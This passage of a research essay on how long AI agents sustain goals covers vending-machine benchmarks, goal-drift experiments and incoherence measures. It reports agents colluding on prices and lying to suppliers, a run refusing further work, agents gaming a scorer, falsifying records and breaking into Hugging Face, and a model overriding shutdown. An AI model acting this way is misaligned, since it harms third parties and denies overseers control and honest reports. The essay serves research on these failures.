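| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

### How the early models failed

Most of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine too early. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and the agent sent its helper to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by checking again that evening.

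In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused to do anything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and spent the rest of the run sending the wholesaler legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Recoveries were rare, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business dead, then noticed the date on an old email more than 800 messages later and resumed selling.

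In all these runs, a false belief entered early and the agent built on it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the failed runs they studied. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a further two thirds of the run. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it.

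In its best run, Sonnet tracked stock and average daily sales for each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human player missed. But it kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from storage. Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the recurring $2 fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the business easier to run. Sales didn't rise, because the agent got stuck waiting for the next day. Without the fee, it often did nothing to make money, even though it had a standing instruction to do so.

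### Did the agents fail when their memory filled up?

The agents' failures were only weakly related to when their 30,000-token memory filled up, even though language models often become less accurate as their input grows. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day it stopped selling, averaged over its runs, and found a correlation of 0.167 across nine models.

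The correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both events later.

The paper's other evidence against the memory explanation is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000. So the agents didn't break down simply because their input had grown long. Losing older facts could still have hurt their performance, since they made poor use of their notes. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary every simulated day but never looked one up.

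### Newer models and competing machines

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000.

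Models earn much less than the estimated potential in Vending-Bench 2. A third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $5,940 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The highest of these is about 11% of the potential. The summary also reports that the top models use their tools steadily all year, whereas the 2025 models used theirs much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs thinks models are getting better at staying coherent and that much of the remaining gap comes from weak business analysis. If so, a low score no longer means that the agent became incoherent.

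A final balance isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the more general point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Newer simulated businesses therefore often score separate parts of the work, or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, with one machine per agent. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That balance isn't comparable with the single-machine scores. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

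An earlier contest had similar results. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won honestly while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he isn't a neutral source.

These agents kept pursuing profit, by means that their instructions probably didn't mention. A price agreement is a simple instrumental step, and it doesn't show how far ahead they planned. An agent that gives up sales now to keep prices high for months is planning far ahead, but one that proposes a price floor so it can undercut it the next day needs to plan only a day or so ahead.

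### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers instead of simulated ones that follow a formula. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the agent that it owned the vending machine, its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent had tools for taking notes and searching the web, and customers could message it through Anthropic's internal chat.

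The first phase lost money. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but that its mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase did better after Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the newer model was better at keeping to the goal of making a profit. Clearer instructions or an extra check on discounts might have been enough to produce it.

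A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000 and had two agents, one to run it and one to act as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the business was ruined even with the second agent, and its orders included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The agent still had the instruction to make money, but it bought things that no vending business could expect to sell at a profit.

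Andon Labs has run seven other real machines, with six language models and more than 500 users, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Total sales were over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, and the company stresses that this is not profit. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news tracker, mentions a later agent called Mona that lost money on one event to gain exposure. That would be a small example of accepting a loss for a later gain, if the agent had decided beforehand that the exposure was worth the money.

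### Goal drift under pressure

Project Vend couldn't separate the effect of customers from the effect of a weak business plan. A controlled experiment can isolate such effects by giving an agent one goal, pushing it towards another, and measuring how far its actions move. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund and could buy and sell stocks at each step, which represented one quarter. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else) told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers arranged the stocks so that no investment served both goals.

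The pressure came through news articles about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy staff and investors, and unrelated technical questions, but nobody ordered the agent to change goals. Once it had started to drift, it also received articles that praised its new direction. Messages worked best when they appealed to qualities that developers train models to have, for example when an investor argued that higher profits would help pensioners.

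In a separate setting, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while as a means to its real one. For example, it might have to build up the fund's assets to a certain value, notice that it had reached that value, and then switch to cutting emissions. This setting tested whether an instrumental goal can replace the final goal.

The researchers scored drift in two ways. Drift through action is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the agent puts 90% of its money into low-emission stocks without pressure and 50% under pressure, the score is 0.4. Drift through inaction is the rise in the share of the agent's holdings that it should have sold after the switch. If these stocks make up 30% of its holdings at the end, compared with 5% in the undisturbed run, the score is 0.25. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

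All four models drifted to some extent. When simply instructed to maximize profits, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for drift through action. Scores were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37, when the goal was to cut emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. The reminder was not enough after a switch to a temporary goal, and drift grew with the time spent on that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

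The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. This matters for long projects because an agent that changes direction also has to undo earlier commitments.

### Copying one's own past

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift simply because the instruction lies further back in the text as the run goes on. They replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

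If the explanation is right, long subgoals are risky in themselves. An agent told to get small shops to use the payment software might spend three weeks building a mailing list. By then its record would consist mostly of examples of building mailing lists, and the original instruction would be one line among thousands of actions.

The experiment is much simpler than that, with only two goals, blunt pressure, and runs that filled little more than 100,000 tokens at their longest. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

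In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an explicit version of the prompt. Every newer model they tested stayed on the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, from the original study, still drifted.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, and showed them its whole record. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version where the goal switched, only GPT-5.1 always returned to the right goal within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept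 the old ones.

This result matters in practice because a project of several weeks won't fit into one context window, so the agent has to continue from notes and records that earlier sessions or other agents left behind. If the plan in those notes has drifted from the original goal, the agent can adopt it even if it would not have drifted by itself.

Another experiment shows that persistence isn't always desirable. The researchers changed the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing it, so the agent's earlier actions contradicted its new instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The test counts continuing as drift, even though it is also a way of keeping a goal. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that hold strongly to their goals may be harder to correct.

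They also built a hospital test, in which the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most newer models resisted that pressure, and all except Qwen3-235B largely recovered when they took over from a drifting agent. The task has fewer tools and simpler choices, which may explain the better results. But an agent that treats the sickest patients first is scored as having drifted, so the test partly measures whether a model will follow an unpleasant instruction.

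### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that abandons its goal may be pursuing another goal or nothing in particular. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a system that is "supercoherent" in its pursuit of the wrong goal. People, however, are intelligent and still a hot mess of inconsistent behaviour. He tested the idea by asking one group to rank AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence and another group to rank them by coherence. The smarter the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group thought it was. A commenter on the post suggested another explanation, that smarter things act in more varied settings, so their behaviour looks more varied too.

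Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors, and several of them work at Anthropic or were fellows there. They ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

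Suppose a shop agent should order 100 cans a week. An agent that orders 130 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, has a squared bias of 900 and a variance of 100, so its total error is 1,000 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. A second agent that orders 110 on average, with a standard deviation of 30, has the same total error but an error-incoherence of 0.9. The first agent seems to be aiming at the wrong number, while the second is erratic.

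Hägele and colleagues used slightly different formulas for multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. For coding tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. On all the tasks and leading models they measured, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent. However, when the researchers told models to reason longer, the errors of all but one became slightly more consistent. This suggests that long reasoning is partly a symptom of a model being unsure of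 its approach, which also makes its answers vary between attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds than smaller ones. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed about as inconsistent or became less consistent, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to carry out the many steps needed to reach it.

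Averaging multiple attempts at a task divides the variance by the number of attempts. This helps with quiz questions, but once an agent has emailed a wholesaler, it can't replace that email with an average of several drafts.

### Why this says little about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that they measure what share of a model's error is inconsistent, not how large that error is. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias term is 0.000001, about 99.9% of its error is inconsistent, but that doesn't show whether it will pursue goals its users oppose. A member of the paper's team replied in the comments that such a model would still be less dangerous, because any wrong goal it pursued would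 vary from one run to the next.

This reply fails if each run is long and does damage on its own. If ten agents each have to win over small shops, one might spend six weeks on newsletter statistics, another on a competitor's customers, and a third on redesigning the software. Their errors would be inconsistent across runs, yet each agent would have pursued a single goal for six weeks. Sustained agency concerns what happens within a run, but the paper compares different runs. Its team accepts this in the comments, where one member writes that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that they did not study whether errors within one run are consistent with each other.

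The choice of tasks matters too, because all the main tests have a right answer that matches what the models learned to aim for in training. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train models towards a badly chosen objective. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example, since it cheated in every run of a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also worked towards a shared aim.

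The LessWrong post adds that the paper leaves out models that hide their real goals. The reply was that such a model would show up as a consistent error. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but until then it would give the right answers, and there would be no error to split into consistent and inconsistent parts.

In METR's repeated runs, an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. This need not contradict the paper, because METR counts all failures as the same result, whereas Hägele and colleagues treat two failed attempts as different if they fail different tests. An agent can therefore fail every attempt at a task in a different way. Differences between failures would matter to a developer who wants to prevent a particular accident, but a record of how each failed run unfolded would be more useful for measuring sustained agency.

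### The port of Bun to Rust

A very long run can also succeed if the goal stays fixed. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the Rust programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The port was 535,496 lines long, about 33 times the size of the bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented for METR and Epoch.

The work ran for 11 days, far longer than any Vending-Bench run, and it must have required some coherence, because later code has to fit earlier code. But as with the toolkit, the old program specifies what the new one should do, so there is little to decide about the goal. Existing tests that check Bun's behaviour from the outside would also apply to the Rust version, and agents that ran them would learn within minutes whether a change had broken something. Subgoals are also easy to find, since the old program is already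 divided into parts.

An agent trying to sell payment software would have none of these advantages, and it could not count on an engineer to correct it. OpenAI's researchers often stepped in on tasks of a few hours, and one engineer has many chances to do so over 11 days. The port is therefore better evidence of what agents can do with a precise specification and a supervisor than of how long they can pursue a goal alone.

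### Do these results follow time horizons?

Few models have both a METR time horizon and a result on one of these tests. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished far ahead of GPT-4o, and in METR's 2025 study its 50% time horizon was two to three times GPT-4o's nine minutes. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on Vending-Bench 2, and METR gave Opus 4.6 about twice GPT-5.2's horizon. In both pairs, the model with the longer horizon also did better on Vending-Bench, but this is weak evidence of a specific link because a generally stronger model tends to do better on almost any test.

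Progress on the simulated shop is also less steady than METR's trend. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, according to a post that Backlist reproduces, which cites the system card for Opus 4.8 (the test report its developer published with it). One reason was that Opus 4.8 coped poorly with other agents that tried to exploit it. METR's tasks don't test how well a model handles such agents.

Goal drift is less closely related to time horizon. After a goal switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted less than GPT-4o, as their horizons would suggest. But given a plain instruction to maximize profits, both drifted more than the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with drift scores above 0.9 compared with 0.5 to 0.6. Among newer models, GPT-5-mini recovered from inherited drift, but the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The developer's training and the wording of the prompt seem to matter at least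 as much as general ability.

The model that earns the most on a test may not be the most dependable. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than twice as much as o3-mini on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Five runs are too few to rank the two on reliability. To find out whether models with longer horizons derail less often, researchers would need to run many models with known horizons through the same simulated year and count derailed runs separately from profits.

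## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: instrumental steps inside a bounded task

In the simulated businesses, people chose the goal and software prompted the agents to continue. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked for days on an aim that nobody had given them, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of it. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

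The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days, and switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

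ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the specified weakness, so many tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

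On 11 July hundreds of these agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they reached Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the attack wound down. Investigators couldn't establish why the agents stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

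### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer that would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Most of their later work aimed to deceive this scorer. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the scoring worked. As part of this effort, agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer graded them.

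The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
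| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the answers online. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another run could contain both an answer and a clue about the scoring. But the investigators' reading fits the agents' situation better, because many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution and could already produce the flag.

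The classification is only rough evidence. The investigators didn't have time to check it in detail, and Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of their analysis. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The figure of 700 participants comes from a similar automated sweep. The evidence for the coverage of the records is stronger, because the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts.

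### An aim nobody set

The case for calling this sustained goal pursuit rests on how much the agents organized without help. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It divided the work into several approaches and sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions, and some began signing messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. The investigators concluded that the group had reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives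 her personal view that the incident is "a major warning shot".

On the other side, the agents sought access in order to solve the test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. None of this required a goal that would outlast the test. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fear of AI systems disempowering humanity depends on a strong claim about how widely goals lead to power-seeking, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish it. The July incident doesn't establish it either, because agents gaining access to systems for the sake of one test is far from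 showing that most goals would lead an agent to seek power over people.

Although their task was bounded, many of the agents knew they were doing something wrong. The instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and the investigators found many agents writing that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some ethical limits held. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through an account the group had no right to use, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But such concerns seldom changed what agents did, and no agent alerted a human.

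A harder problem for this reading is that some agents lowered their own chances of success to help the others. They ran experiments to learn how the scorer or the target programs worked, though these could end their own runs and only other agents could use the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this.

But most of these agents had little to lose. Some had nearly used up their budget, and others had already seen the flag, which they thought would disqualify them. One agent still had a very large budget, but it agreed to an experiment under pressure from others after reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed planting scripts to report on the scorer removed its own script minutes before submitting. It estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and thought the script would help in fewer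 than 5% of cases.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. The agents therefore probably helped each other more because of this training than because they shared a long-term plan. I think they are best described as pursuing a goal somewhat wider than their individual tasks but still confined to the test.

### How the agents did on the five parts of sustained agency

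The agents did best at setting subgoals. Without being given a list of projects, they split a vague aim (getting impossible tasks accepted) into lines of work, assigned them and dropped some that failed. This is better evidence about the group than about individual agents, because a quarter of the agents classified in the table were carrying out an assignment from another agent, and joining an existing project shows only that an agent can follow one.

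The agents pursued a passing score through several changes of method, but abandoned the instruction to use only the specified weakness, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. The break-in doesn't seem to have replaced the aim of passing, at least for the main coordinator. The coordinator apparently lost interest in the break-in once its helpers found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Other agents' actions were much less closely tied to the goal. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, often without a clear account of how it would help them. For many of them, following the group explains the behaviour as well as a plan does.

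The agents were weakest at judging their own progress. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts, so the flags the agents could produce on the first night would have passed. As in the vending-machine runs, days of work rested on a false belief, here that a scorer would read the transcripts. An agent couldn't test a flag by submitting it, because submitting ended its run. To get round this, the agents left scripts that would send information to the board after submission, and one script revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. That was a sensible way to seek feedback, but the investigators describe no agent that discovered the mistake.

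The group recovered from errors better than its members did. When an agent fell silent after trying to force its own system to restart, others warned within minutes against repeating the experiment. When a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it then stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file from its own copy. Notes on the board also survived restarts that wiped agents' recent memory. But the group coped badly with losing its leaders. The eleven agents that Sol rated as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. The simultaneous loss of many other agents and the lack of useful findings probably contributed to the fall.

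There is some evidence that the agents planned ahead, over days at most. They often mentioned how much budget they had left, and their roles tended to depend on it. Agents with a lot left coordinated projects and recruited others, while those with little left ran the experiments that might end their runs. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents weighed an investment against the time remaining. But the evidence consists of examples, not counts, and coordinators often chose agents for the risky work because those agents were nearly finished, so an agent that accepted hadn't necessarily planned anything. The investigators thought the agents' attempts to get past automated security checks looked short-sighted, since they mostly dealt with whatever blocked the next move.

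Running for days is not evidence of a long time horizon either. Failed runs can take a long time, as they did in the study by Wang and colleagues, and a model can spend any amount of time on an impossible task. The research model's time horizon doesn't seem to be public, and the investigators couldn't run the model to measure it.

### Cheap steps pay even in short tasks

The three-day tool in the earlier example is worth building only if more than 18 days of work remain. The July agents had far less time than that but still took many instrumental steps, partly because the steps took so little time.

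On an impossible task, an agent loses nothing by abandoning honest work. Suppose an agent has six hours left, and searching for information about the scorer would take five of them and give it a 2% chance of passing. If honest work would succeed 50% of the time in six hours and 20% of the time in one, the search would lower the agent's chance of passing by about 30 percentage points and add back at most two. If honest work can't succeed, the search raises the chance from zero to 2%. An agent that concludes honest work can't succeed therefore has a reason to search, even if it has far less than 18 days left and the search will probably fail.

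Sharing further reduces the effort each agent has to put in. If 100 agents split the three days of work evenly and all use the tool, each contributes 0.03 days, and the tool saves time overall for any agent with more than 0.18 days of work left, or about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day. The calculation ignores the effort of coordinating, which was considerable in July, when agents sometimes overwrote each other's work. But an agent that arrived late could copy what others had built and avoid most of that effort.

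A modest time horizon therefore doesn't rule out instrumental steps, including harmful ones such as taking credentials or gaining access to more computers. A short planning horizon should rule out steps whose benefits come only weeks later, such as building trust with people or accumulating money. None of the July projects needed steps of that kind.

### Do longer tasks bring more instrumental steps?

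A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies only a task's length or budget and counts unrequested instrumental steps, though it could have missed one. The closest evidence is OpenAI's own analysis of the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI gave agents different reasoning-token budgets and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their environment and end up on the message board.

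This could happen even if agents ignore how much time they have. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board each hour, it finds it in 5% of five-hour runs and 39% of 50-hour runs. Comparing the first five hours of both kinds of run would help separate the effect of opportunity from that of planning. If agents with 50 hours probe more in that period than agents with only five, they are probably taking the remaining time into account.

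Agents seem to have turned to the board mostly when they were making no progress on their assigned tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, though not every unsolved task is impossible.

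A controlled experiment on short tasks supports the same conclusion. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official route and a useful shortcut. In one task, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline, and it can ask for more capacity or use a privileged account that isn't assigned to it. The researchers varied eight conditions, such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether the official route worked, and ran each combination three times.

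Agents took an instrumental shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version, or about 33 more runs out of 210. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, so the tendency differs a lot between models. The study didn't vary task length, but it shows that agents take such steps in tasks far shorter than the July runs. According to the study, a shortcut isn't necessarily the result of strategic planning.

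*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes other short examples. Models playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another test, models sometimes overrode a shutdown command during a series of maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis traced much of the shutdown result to ambiguous instructions. The chess case is therefore the better comparison with the July break-in.

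After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. OpenAI also found that probing for unintended tools had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, which sometimes rewarded it. An agent trained this way may do the same whether it has an hour left or a week. An experiment on task length would therefore need to hold the model and harness fixed, give agents one, ten and 100 hours on both a solvable and a blocked version of the same task, and count instrumental steps per hour as well as per run.
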